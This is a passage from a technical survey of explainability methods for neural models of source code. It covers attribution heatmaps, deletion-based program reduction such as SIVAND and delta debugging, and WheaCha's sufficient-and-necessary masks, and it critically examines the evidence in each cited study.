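| 2, `char buf[16];` | 6 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 3, `log_event(...);` | 19 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4, `strcpy(buf, name);` | 7 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Summing the token scores puts the logging line first, but only because it has 19 tokens with a score of 0.02 each. Averaging them puts the `strcpy` line first, but averaging is biased toward short lines. If the closing brace on line 5 had a score of 0.05, that line would have the highest mean in the function.

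When token scores from a complete method such as integrated gradients are summed by line, the line scores still add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. But scores with opposite signs can cancel. A line with one token at 0.3 and another at −0.3 scores zero, even though both tokens affected the prediction.

Nesting in syntax trees creates another problem. If scores are never negative and each statement's score is the sum of the scores of everything inside it, a loop always scores at least as high as any statement in its body.

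### Activation maps over code

CAM and Grad-CAM can also be applied to convolutional networks that take code as input. When the filters slide along a sequence of tokens, each feature map has one activation per position, and the heatmap has one value per position. TBCNN, one of eight code models that Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, instead slides its filters over small subtrees of the syntax tree, so its activation map would colour nodes of the tree.

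These networks may use max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each feature map. Suppose a filter responds to copying functions, with an activation of 5 at `strcpy`, 4 at a distant `memcpy` and 0 elsewhere, and its output weight is 1. The score is 5, and the gradient is 1 at `strcpy` and 0 everywhere else. Because Grad-CAM gives the whole feature map one weight, `memcpy` appears 80% as bright as `strcpy`, even though deleting `memcpy` would leave the score unchanged. HiResCAM marks only `strcpy`. Its map is correct for this input, but it doesn't show that deleting `strcpy` would lower the score only to 4, because `memcpy` would then have the largest activation.

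### Integrated gradients across eight code models

Han and colleagues chose integrated gradients because they wanted a method that worked on all eight of their models, several of which have no attention weights. Six use syntax trees, and the other two, an LSTM and a transformer, take the program as plain text. The tasks were to classify programs by what they do, detect whether two programs do the same thing, and find code that matches an English query.

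Han and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros as the baseline and checked whether the models gave a neutral output for it. When comparing two programs, a model should give an output near zero if one program's embeddings are all zeros. The output was 0.00 for TBCNN, but 0.17 for code2vec and 0.25 for the LSTM. For code search, the LSTM's average similarity score was 0.36. They consider the baseline generally satisfactory, but it clearly isn't neutral for the LSTM on these two tasks. Integrated gradients doesn't explain the part of the LSTM's output that is already there without any code.

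For classification, they tested whether the average output was uniform over 104 classes and found no significant departure. If they applied the chi-square test directly to the probabilities, as their description suggests, they couldn't have found one. Even with all the probability on one class, the statistic would be 103, below the usual significance threshold of about 128.

The highlights mark the top 60% of tokens in three colours, even when the scores are low. One example is a short C program that reverses the digits of a number. Three of the four models that classified it correctly gave high scores to the line with the `for` loop, and three of the four that failed gave that line very low scores. AutoenCODE, a model that merges tree nodes pair by pair, gave high scores to the statements that reverse the digits but still misclassified the program.

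Han and colleagues also averaged the scores across programs for each type of syntax-tree node. In programs of the digit-reversing class, the two best tree-based models gave high scores to both control statements and expressions, while AutoenCODE, the worst, gave them the lowest scores. They conclude that good models capture the key tokens for a task.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers decided which tokens were key by reading the programs, so their results show only that the highlights look plausible to a human reader. They did not delete the highlighted tokens to see whether the predictions changed. It's also unclear what the classification highlights measure. According to the paper, they divide up the sum of the differences between two output vectors. If the outputs are probabilities, each vector adds up to 1, so that sum is always zero.

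Their results also show a limit of colouring source text. In the code search example, TBCNN's scores fell mostly on internal nodes of the tree, which have no token of their own, so most of the program stayed uncoloured. A reader could easily conclude that the model had used very little of the program.

### Attention checked by deleting statements

In *AutoFocus*, Bui, Yu and Jiang (2019) compared attention scores with the effect of deleting code. Their network represents a program as a graph built from its syntax tree, and an attention layer at the end gives each node a weight. They added up the weights within each statement to get its attention score. Then they deleted one statement at a time, together with everything nested in it, and recorded how the network's confidence in the correct class changed. Because the network works on graphs, it can process the remaining nodes even if the program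 no longer compiles.

The data consisted of 1,023 Java programs that implement ten sorting algorithms, and the network named the algorithm correctly for 85% of the test programs. The correlation within a program between a statement's attention score and the effect of deleting it averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.26 across programs. Bui and colleagues call this correlation strong and use it to justify interpreting the network through attention.

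Statement size may explain much of the 0.65 correlation, which makes attention look more useful here than in the dispute over LSTMs. If the network gave every node the same weight, a loop with 30 nodes would have ten times the attention score of an assignment with three, and deleting the loop would also remove far more of the program. The two measures could then correlate well even though the attention weights contained no information. A baseline that scored statements by size alone would have addressed this. The study also covers only one network and one narrow task.

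### Language models that write code

A language model that generates code makes a new prediction for every token, so a single completion can need dozens of explanations. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeQ, which produces a mask for each generated token and then summarises thousands of masks by type of code.

To explain a token $w_t$, CodeQ starts with an empty set $r$ and repeatedly adds the earlier token that raises the probability of $w_t$ the most:

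$$r \leftarrow r \cup \Big\{\arg\max_{j \notin r} P\big(w_t \mid r \cup \{j\}\big)\Big\}.$$

The method searches greedily for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the prediction. In one example, the set for the token `else` contained `if` and `=` but also `Python`, `self`, `context` and a line break. A greedy search can miss the smallest set. If two tokens together determine the prediction but neither helps alone, the search may add other tokens before either of them.

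This only works if the model can handle very incomplete input, so Khati and colleagues first fine-tuned it on text with randomly missing tokens. Fine-tuning partly meets the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

The next step uses a parser to assign each token to a category, such as loops, punctuation or identifiers. Khati and colleagues applied this to codeparrot-small, a Python model with only 110 million parameters, and to BART-large, which they trained to write Java tests. For codeparrot-small, they used four sets of 100 prompts and generated 30 completions per prompt.

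They report that grouping tokens into categories cut the entropy of the explanations, a measure of their unpredictability in bits, by 46 to 52%, and they take this as evidence that the categories capture real structure. But merging outcomes never raises entropy, and going from many thousands of tokens to a few categories nearly always lowers it a lot. Random categories of the same sizes would lower it by about as much.

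Their main finding is that codeparrot-small relies more on shallow syntax than on program logic. For prompts with a function signature and part of its body, punctuation appeared in the explanations about 36,600 times per round of completions, conditionals 328 times and loops 261 times. These counts aren't adjusted for how common each category is in the prompts, and Python code has far more punctuation than loop keywords. When loop tokens did appear, their median probability was higher than that of punctuation (0.092 against 0.058). So the claim about shallow syntax may be true, but the counts alone don't establish it. The largest category, with 180,000 appearances, was "errors", which presumably contains text that the parser couldn't fit into a syntax tree because the programs were unfinished.

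In a study, 37 researchers and students marked the tokens they thought were responsible for ten outputs, eight of which were wrong. The intersection over union of their marks and CodeQ's masks was 0.074 for Python completions and 0.306 for Java tests. For comparison, two sets of seven tokens with one token in common would score 0.077. Khati and colleagues interpret this as a gap between human and machine reasoning. The low overlap could also be due to a poor greedy search, and participants could not know what the model had used. Most participants found the explanations informative (78% for completions), but only 52% found the diagrams for completions easy to read. The study did not compare CodeQ with other explanation methods.

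FeatureSHAP, from Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, explains a whole output at once and treats groups of related tokens as units. It has three components:

- A splitter divides the input. For code, a parser separates the function signature and each top-level statement. For a written task description, a language model cuts the text into meaningful pieces without changing any words.
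- A modifier removes some of the pieces, and the model generates a new output from the rest.
- A comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original. These similarities take the place of the class score in the Shapley formula.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Grouping tokens makes the computation feasible. Two hundred tokens might become eight pieces, which have only 256 subsets, although the model must still generate a complete new output for each subset.

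To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. They kept only the prompts for which the output stayed exactly the same, so a good method should give the inserted sentence a score near zero. FeatureSHAP's scores for it averaged between 0.010 and 0.049 across four models and two tasks, while random scores averaged 0.16 to 0.19. In a harder version, the inserted piece came from another prompt in the same collection, and the competitor was a language model that guessed the scores from the prompt and the output. FeatureSHAP had the lower average in five of eight comparisons.

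Passing this test is necessary but gives little information about the scores of the relevant pieces. Simple occlusion would get a perfect result, because removing the inserted sentence leaves the output unchanged by construction. The selection also leaves out most of the data. For code generation, between 127 and 395 of 1,140 prompts remained in the test with nonsense sentences.

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people, mostly graduate students, to rate six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both usefulness and what the survey called faithfulness. For faithfulness, participants judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the ones that mattered most to the output, so their ratings measure plausibility. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

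### Do the highlighted lines contain the vulnerability?

Vulnerability detectors usually label a whole function as vulnerable or safe. Developers also want to know which lines are at fault, and some tools try to show this by highlighting lines. LineVul, for instance, highlights the lines that receive the most attention in its first layer. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) proposes Detection Alignment, a measure of whether the lines that influence a detector are the vulnerable ones.

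It adds up the token scores in each line and rescales the results to values $r_l$ between 0 and 1. Let $g_l$ be 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. Then

$$\text{DA} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}.$$

DA is intersection over union with partial membership. The numerator is the total score of the vulnerable lines. The denominator is the number of vulnerable lines plus the total score of all other lines. A vulnerable function that the detector misses gets a DA of 0, and the reported figure is the average over all vulnerable functions.

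Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on each of three collections of C and C++ functions. They tested the resulting models on the BigVul collection, which marks the flawed lines. The table shows the results for four ways of scoring tokens. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer, with special rules for attention. The F1 scores are for classifying whole functions. The researchers left out LineVul trained on PrimeVul because its F1 was below 0.01.

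| Training data | Detector | F1 | DA: attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
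| | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

No score exceeds 0.14, even for detectors with an F1 above 0.9. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors base most of their correct predictions on non-vulnerable lines, and suspect spurious correlations in the data.

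The scores look worse than they are, because DA depends heavily on how widely a highlight spreads. If one line of a 20-line function is vulnerable and has the maximum score of 1, while every other line has 0.4, then DA is $1/(1 + 19 \times 0.4) = 0.12$. The vulnerable line still ranks first, and a developer who started there would find the bug at once. With equal scores for all lines, DA would be 0.05. The study doesn't compare its results with uniform or random highlights, so it's hard to say how bad 0.12 is.

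This problem is worse for the three detectors trained on Devign. About 6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of about 0.1, and these detectors did little better. Yet their DA is similar to that of the detectors trained on BigVul, and sometimes higher. A detector that flags nearly every function rarely gets a zero for missing a vulnerable one, which raises its average.

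Two further problems probably lower the scores. The detectors accept only 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were longer, so the flawed line may lie in the part that the detector never received. The marked lines may also be incomplete. A programmer might fix the bug in the `greet` function by changing only line 4. DA would then penalise a highlight on line 2, even though a detector would need that line to identify the bug correctly.

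### An unfaithful highlight or a wrong cue

Even a low DA that is warranted has two possible explanations. The detector may rely on the wrong lines, which the highlight correctly shows, or it may rely on the vulnerable lines while the highlight marks other lines.

One example from Pintore and colleagues could show a flaw in either the detector or the highlight. A function copies a string with `strcpy` without checking its length. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged the function, but its first-layer attention was highest on other lines, including one with `memcpy`. DA was 0.04. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, `memcpy` occurs in 766 and `strcpy` in only 36, so Pintore and colleagues suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. The counts would support this only if `memcpy` were rarer in the safe functions, for which the paper gives no figures.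 The highlight is also doubtful, since first-layer attention is a poor guide to how later layers use a token.

Editing the program could distinguish between the two explanations. One edit repairs the flaw, for example by limiting how many characters the function copies. Another replaces the `memcpy` call with an equivalent loop. If the predicted probability of a vulnerability stays high after the repair but falls when `memcpy` is replaced, the detector relied on the call rather than the flaw, and the highlight correctly showed this. If the repair lowers the probability and the loop makes no difference, the highlight was wrong. Both edits leave a valid program, so broken syntax is less likely to affect the result than in a deletion test. The test would still require many functions and several versions of each edit, because any single rewrite introduces new tokens that may themselves affect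 the detector.

Agreement between the four scoring methods is weaker evidence. It makes a fault in any one method less likely, but several methods can be wrong together, as in the experiment with GPT-2 Small. Performance on new data is more informative about the detector. The PrimeVul detectors did badly on BigVul, which could be because they had learned cues specific to their training data, though differences in labelling could also explain it.

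### Highlights that change with variable names

Renaming variables is a simple way to test an explanation, because the program still does the same thing. In *Robin*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) renamed variables such as `a`, `b` and `m` to `S`, `shuchu` and `Q` in a program that checks whether two strings are equal. TBCNN still predicted the same class. They then used an explainer that deletes features and measures the change in the prediction to list the five most important features of each version. The two lists shared only one feature.

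Li and colleagues attribute the changed highlights to the explainer, which they say overfits to the noise in individual examples. But the classifier could also be responsible. If TBCNN uses variable names, it may predict the same class from different parts of the code after the renaming, and a faithful highlight should then change. One could test this by renaming only the variables that the explainer marked and comparing the effect with that of renaming the others.

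Their method, Robin, trains a neural network to pick the $k$ most important features of a program, much as the Explainer does for images. Two other networks are trained with it to classify programs, one from the selected features, which should do well, and one from the remaining features, which should do badly. Because both train on incomplete programs, these inputs are no longer out of distribution for them. To make the selection stable, the researchers rewrite each program in a different style, keep the versions that don't change the classifier's prediction, and penalise the feature-selecting network when it selects different features for them. They also train on mixtures of the original and rewritten programs' feature vectors.

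Li and colleagues report that their method is, on average, almost 16 times as robust as three existing explainers. Its fidelity, meaning how well the selected features preserve the prediction, was 67% higher on the added networks but only 6% higher on the original classifier. The 6% figure is the relevant one for understanding that classifier, since the added networks are different models, as in ROAR.

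The gain in robustness is also less impressive than it sounds, because Robin's training directly rewards stability. An explainer that always marked the first five tokens of a program would be perfectly stable under renaming. If a classifier depends on variable names, training the explainer to ignore them hides a weakness developers would want to know about.

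## Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

Robin marks the $k$ most important features of a program, so someone has to choose $k$, and a mask made from scores needs a threshold. Another approach avoids both choices by deleting parts of the program for as long as the model makes the same prediction. The code left at the end is the mask. It is a sufficient subset by construction, because the search has already run the model on it and got the original prediction.

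### Delta debugging on six tokens

The search procedure, delta debugging, comes from software testing. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed it to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla browser, which often included long web pages that were mostly irrelevant to the crash. Their algorithm, ddmin, deletes pieces of an input as long as the program still crashes. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) and *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) independently applied it to neural networks that read code, deleting pieces of a program as long as the network still gives the same prediction.

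The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Split the program into $n$ parts of about equal size, starting with $n = 2$.
2. Run the model on each part alone. If a part gives the original prediction, continue with that part and set $n$ back to 2.
3. Otherwise, run the model on each complement, which is the program without one of the parts. If a complement gives the original prediction, continue with it and lower $n$ by one, but not below 2.
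4. If no part or complement works, double $n$, up to one part per token. If every part is already a single token, stop.

Suppose a model predicts a method's name from the six tokens `items . add ( x )`. The model accepts any sequence of tokens and predicts `addItem` exactly when both `items` and `add` are present.

| Current tokens | $n$ | Result of the tests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `items . add ( x )` | 2 | the part `items . add` works | continue with this part |
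| `items . add` | 2 | neither `items` nor `. add` works | refine to single tokens |
| `items . add` | 3 | no single token works, but the complement `items add` does | continue with this complement |
| `items add` | 2 | neither token works alone | stop |

The search needs only six runs of the model after the original prediction, while testing every subset would take 64.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any single remaining token changes the prediction. Deleting two tokens together might still preserve the prediction. For example, if the model accepts only code that parses, deleting just one of the inner brackets in `f((x))` makes the input invalid, but deleting both leaves `f(x)`.

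*SkillReducer* (2026), which shortens the descriptions of skills for AI agents, states a stronger guarantee that no smaller part of the result is sufficient. This holds only if the prediction is monotone, meaning that adding code to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. In that case, if a smaller part of the result were sufficient, it would stay sufficient after adding back all but one of the missing tokens. The search could then have deleted that one token by itself, which contradicts 1-minimality. Even with a monotone prediction, a shorter sufficient subset may exist elsewhere in the program.

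### SIVAND

Rabin and colleagues tested their version, SIVAND, on two tasks. In the first, Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict the names of Java methods. Both models read paths through the syntax tree, so SIVAND could give them only code that parses. In the second, a recurrent network (RNN) and a transformer try to locate a misused variable in a Python function and choose one that should replace it. The table shows averages for correct predictions.

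| Model | Task | Removable tokens deleted | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | method names | 62% | 106 s |
| Code2Seq | method names | 61% | 59 s |
| RNN | variable misuse | 94% | 3.7 s |
| Transformer | variable misuse | 89% | 3.0 s |

The percentages for variable misuse understate the length of the final programs because they exclude variables. SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since any of them might be the answer. Overall, the final programs had between a fifth and half as many tokens as the originals.

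Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on a few simple syntactic patterns. In one example, Code2Vec correctly predicted the name `onCreate` for an Android method that called `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)` and then set up the screen. SIVAND reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` by deleting single characters instead of tokens. The first `onCreate` is the name to be predicted, so the call in the body is almost the only evidence left. The model needed neither the screen setup nor the word `super`, which would tell a programmer that the method overrides another of the same name.

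In another example, a Python function passed the variable `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`, and only afterwards assigned a value to `mtime`. The RNN's minimal program mainly preserved the faulty call, while the transformer's preserved the later assignment. Both are reasonable clues to the bug, so a small mask doesn't necessarily mean that a model found a bad shortcut. The size of the mask also doesn't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones, since SIVAND removed an average of 62.9% of the input for correct predictions and 64.8% for incorrect ones.

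The parser also had a large effect on the method-name masks. For Code2Vec, SIVAND tried about 351 candidates per program. Only 37 of them parsed, and 34 of those kept the prediction. Many brackets and keywords therefore probably remain in these masks because the code would not parse without them, so their presence isn't evidence of what Code2Vec uses.

SIVAND's masks shared 64% of their tokens with the tokens that received the most attention in Code2Vec, 73% in Code2Seq and 86% in the transformer. These figures are less impressive than they look, because if a mask keeps about 40% of a program, a random selection of the same size would share about 40% with it. The transformer's masks also had to contain all the variables, which are the tokens that the model's answers point to.

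### Is the bug still in the remaining code?

Suneja and colleagues used the same kind of search to test vulnerability detectors. They start with a function that has a known bug and that the detector flags as vulnerable. The search accepts a smaller version only if it compiles, the detector still flags it, and it contains either the original bug or no bug at all. The program analysis tool Infer then checks whether the final version still has the bug. If the bug is gone, the detector didn't need it to make its prediction.

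One function copied 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced version had an empty loop and no copying statement, but a convolutional neural network (CNN) still flagged it.

Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Signal-aware recall (SAR) counts a detection only if the bug survives the reduction:

$$\text{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN}.$$

Here $TP'$ is the number of detections in which the bug remains, $FN'$ the number in which it disappears, and $FN$ the number of vulnerable functions the detector missed. The table covers three detectors, including a graph neural network (GNN), on two artificial collections of code and one taken from open-source projects. The last column is SAR divided by recall.

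| Dataset | Detector | Recall | SAR | Detections that keep the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet (artificial) | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
| | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

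The drop from recall to SAR is strong evidence that the detectors can flag code for reasons unrelated to the bug. But SAR may not measure how much each detector has learned about bugs. The last column is highest on the GitHub functions, where the detectors' accuracy was only 57 to 60%, and within each dataset it is almost the same for three very different networks.

On the artificial datasets, the three detectors also agreed on more than 90% of the functions in which the bug survived. Suneja and colleagues infer that the networks learned the same quirks of the data. But all three reductions had to satisfy the same compiler and bug checker, which may have prevented the search from deleting the same lines. Running the search on a detector that flags everything would show how often the bug survives because of these checks alone.

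On Juliet, 14% of the CNN's detections were functions that could not be shrunk at all, mostly because they needed Windows files and did not compile on the researchers' Linux system. Since these functions still contain the bug, the formula appears to count them in the detector's favour, which would account for about 14 of the CNN's 77 points.

Suneja and colleagues describe SAR as an upper bound on signal awareness, because an even smaller version without the bug might exist. But SAR can also underestimate it. Suppose a function contains both a bug and a misleading cue, and the detector would flag it for either one. If the search deletes the bug first, the cue preserves the prediction and the detection is counted as unaware, although the detector can recognise the bug.

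### Deleting along the syntax tree

Ordinary ddmin wastes most of its attempts on code that doesn't parse, because its cuts ignore where statements begin and end. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced it with Perses, an existing tool that works on the syntax tree. Perses removes a branch only if the remaining program follows the grammar, and it continues until it can't remove another branch without changing the prediction. It can therefore delete a statement, along with its brackets and semicolon, in one step.

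On Code2Vec and Code2Seq, this version removed 20% more tokens on average than ddmin, with 70% fewer reduction steps and in about half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, the time fell from 17 to 8 minutes. These times exclude model loading, which the Perses version repeated at every step, so the practical gain may be smaller.

The researchers also looked for key features, their term for tokens that appear in at least half of the reduced programs with the same predicted name. For Code2Seq and the syntax-guided search, `void` was the only key feature of both `setUp` and `init`, so it can't explain why the model chose one name over the other.

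A renaming experiment gives better support for the masks. Renaming a variable to `var` in the original programs changed Code2Seq's prediction in 14% of cases, and in 38% when the variable was on the list of key features. The list evidently includes names that also affect the model in the full program, although most renamings still made no difference. In the reduced programs, renaming changed the prediction in 65% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the names matter, because a reduced program contains little else to support the original prediction.

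### Why the remaining code may not be the reason

A mask found by deletion shows that the remaining code is enough for the prediction, but the model may have used other code in the full program. Software testers have a similar problem when they shorten an input that crashes a program, because the shorter input may cause a different crash. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system for translating old COBOL programs, gives the example of a program that crashes at one line on the input "abc" and at another on "ab". Delta debugging still shortens "abc" to "ab" because the program crashes on both. SEDCoT therefore gives its language model the full input first and uses the shortened one only in the final round of repair.

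The mask also depends on the order of deletion. In the six-token example, suppose either `items` or `add` were enough for the prediction. Testing the parts from left to right would leave `items`, and from right to left would leave `add`. Both masks are 1-minimal, but neither shows that the other token would also be enough. Neither token is necessary, so both masks would fail the test in *WheaCha*.

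Real models behave similarly. Code2Seq correctly named one method `main`, and Rabin and colleagues reduced that method in three ways. Deleting characters left an identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and deleting branches of the syntax tree left the method's signature. They present these as multiple explanations of one prediction, which is fair if a reader sees all three. A reader who saw only the first might wrongly expect renaming `Main` to change the prediction.

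*AutoDiDact* (2026) describes two newer search tools that add to this variety. ProbDD uses a probabilistic model to decide what to delete next, while drdd changes when the search restarts but still produces 1-minimal results. Comparing masks from several search orders would at least show which tokens remain in all of them.

The order matters even more when predictions are not monotone. For seq-GNN, the log statement was sufficient alone but not always with other code around it. Similarly, Suneja and colleagues report that adding the harmless line `a = 43;` after a faulty statement changed a vulnerability detector's prediction from vulnerable to safe, even though the detector had an F1 of 0.99. In the `onCreate` example, the score for the correct name fell from 1.0 to 0.62 and then 0.46 as SIVAND deleted characters, but rose to 0.86 after further deletions. A search can therefore stop too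 early if every single deletion changes the prediction but deleting more at once would restore it.

The short programs are also out of distribution. Requiring correct syntax only partly solves this, since hardly any programmer would write `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. Rabin and colleagues interpret the stable predictions as a sign that the naturalness of code barely affects the models. But a method-naming model must output a name even for an almost empty method. If its usual output for an empty `void` method is `init`, then shrinking an `init` method to nearly nothing will preserve the prediction without explaining why the model predicted that name for the original. Running the model on an empty method first would detect this.

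With Code2Vec, about nine in ten of the fragments that parsed kept the original prediction. So although the search tries hundreds of fragments, luck seems unlikely to be the main reason it finds strange ones that keep the prediction.

### Reduction with large language models

Recent work with large language models has mostly used reduction to shorten the model's prompt rather than to explain its predictions. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025), for example, shortens the input that makes a program fail, then passes the shortened input to a model that repairs the program.

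*Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution* (Jia, Barr and Mechtaev, 2026) comes closer to a mask over code. It describes a search for the parts of a software project that a model needs to fix a reported bug. The search first tries to delete whole files, then functions, then blocks of statements. It accepts a deletion if at least half of the patches the model generates still pass all tests. For the 3,157 bugs where the search found a sufficient selection of code, about 4 of 50 segments remained on average.

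These masks show what helped the model write a working patch, but not why it wrote a particular one, because the test accepts any patch that works. Jia and colleagues also note that sufficient selections are generally not unique, for instance when either of two helper functions would be enough.

Their results clearly show that predictions are not always monotone. The full selection of code can distract a model so much that it fails, which leaves no successful result to preserve while deleting code. The researchers therefore first search for a smaller selection that works. Without this step, they could minimise only about half as many cases. They also trained a small model on the masks to select code for new bugs. On a separate set of 500 bugs, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 239 with all the retrieved code, 231 with none of it and 261 with the code the small model selected.

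In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied ddmin to a prompt containing worked examples of how to turn descriptions of Python functions into logical formulas. A deletion counted as successful only if the model gave the original formulas for two test questions and gave them again when asked a second time. Asking twice helps because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, which older classifiers rarely do.

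Across six models and two randomness settings, the search removed an average of 65% of the characters, with a range of 38% to 87%. Changing only the randomness setting lowered the share for Qwen-2.5-32B from 70% to 56%. Even with the second check and randomness set to zero, two of the six models did not consistently reproduce the original results in ten further runs.

Alfageeh and colleagues also gave each model the prompts shortened for the others. With randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%, but the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked for no other model. The study used a single prompt, so the percentages may not hold for other prompts. It does show that text that is unnecessary for one model may be necessary for another, so a mask found with one model may not explain the same prediction by a different one.

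## Program subsets that are both sufficient and necessary

The code left by SIVAND's search is sufficient for the prediction, but it may not be necessary in the full program. Wang and colleagues designed WheaCha to find code that is both sufficient and necessary. It splits a program into "wheat", the tokens that are the reason for the prediction, and "chaff", everything else. The idea first appeared in *Demystifying Code Summarization Models* (Wang, Gao and Wang, 2021), an earlier version of the WheaCha preprint.

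For a program $P$ and a model $M$, the wheat $W$ has to meet four conditions:

1. Constituent: the tokens of $W$ all occur in $P$, in the same order.
2. Sufficient: $M(W) = M(P)$.
3. Necessary: $M(P \setminus W) \neq M(P)$, where $P \setminus W$ is the program without $W$.
4. Minimum: no shorter selection of tokens meets the first three conditions.

In the `addItem` method, `log("Add item;");` is sufficient but not necessary, while `mItems.add();` is both. The necessity test removes only the wheat, `mItems.add();`, from the full statement `mItems.add(position, genItem());`, leaving `position` and `genItem()` in the method body as separate fragments.

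Many selections of tokens are not valid code, and most of these models need code that parses. Wang and colleagues therefore complete such fragments with filler names that the model never saw in training. For example, a lone variable `var` might become `filler = var;` or `filler(var);`. They count the variable as sufficient only if the model makes its original prediction on every such version. When the necessity test removes a name, a filler replaces it.

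### Reduce and Mutate

A program of 50 tokens has about $10^{15}$ subsets, far too many to test. WheaCha's search tool, HuoYan, first looks for a few statements that are sufficient and necessary, then removes the unneeded parts of those statements.

The first step, Reduce, flattens the method into a list of statements. The parameter list counts as a statement, as does the condition of a loop or an `if`. Reduce tests each statement alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first selection that is both sufficient and necessary. A method with 20 statements has $20 + 190 + 1{,}140 = 1{,}350$ selections of up to three statements, out of more than a million subsets. For the four models in the early version, none of the more than 15 million methods needed more than three statements. One statement was enough for 83.1%, two for 15.7% and three for the remaining 1.2%.

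The second step, Mutate, tries to delete each node in the syntax tree of the remaining code or replace its name with a filler, and keeps the change if the code still passes both tests. In the `addItem` example, Mutate removes the arguments `position` and `genItem()` and leaves `mItems.add();`.

Delta debugging could in principle use the same two tests. When Wang and colleagues tried this on the `addItem` method, the search stopped at the five tokens `size return mItems add position`. The shorter selection `mItems add` would also have passed, but the search never reached it because every smaller selection it tried failed. Removing `size`, for example, leaves `return mItems add position`, which is not sufficient even though it contains `mItems add`. Because the prediction isn't monotone, a search that only moves from one passing selection to a slightly smaller one can miss even smaller selections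 that pass. Reduce avoids this at the level of statements because it starts with the smallest selections.

Mutate can still get stuck, so HuoYan does not guarantee the shortest possible mask. To check how often it fails, Wang and colleagues tested all shorter selections of tokens for 79,208 masks. This took almost three months, and they never found a shorter mask that worked. They could only check methods with few tokens or small masks, so the result is strong evidence for short methods but weaker evidence for long ones. In an earlier experiment, a simpler version that kept removing statements until one of the tests failed gave comparable results, which suggests that the exhaustive first step may matter less than expected.

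### What the masks contain

The masks in the exhaustive check averaged 7.5 to 10.1 tokens, depending on the model, and the methods had about six to eight statements. Over the full datasets, the early version reports averages below seven tokens for two of its four models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the masks consist of simple syntax or even just identifier names. They tested no model larger than CodeBERT, a transformer from 2020, so the finding may not hold for today's large language models.

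For example, code2seq correctly predicted the name `handleMessage` for an Android method that adjusts a camera's focus in response to a message. The mask contains the return type `void`, the parameter name `message` and the identifier `what`. How the code used `what` did not affect the prediction, which was the same for `if (what) { }`, `what++;` and four other statements. Given only the code outside the mask, code2seq predicted `setCameraFocus`, which arguably describes the method better.

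Wang and colleagues then pasted a complete sorting routine into this small method. code2seq recognised the routine on its own, but still predicted `handleMessage` for the combined code. In another example, they inserted the `addItem` mask into a branch that never runs, in a method that code2seq had correctly named `setClassLoader`. The prediction changed to `addItem`. These experiments are better evidence for the masks than the two defining tests, because they test whether a mask predicts the model's output on a different program. But they are selected examples, and a measure of how often a mask from one program overrides the rest of another would be more convincing.

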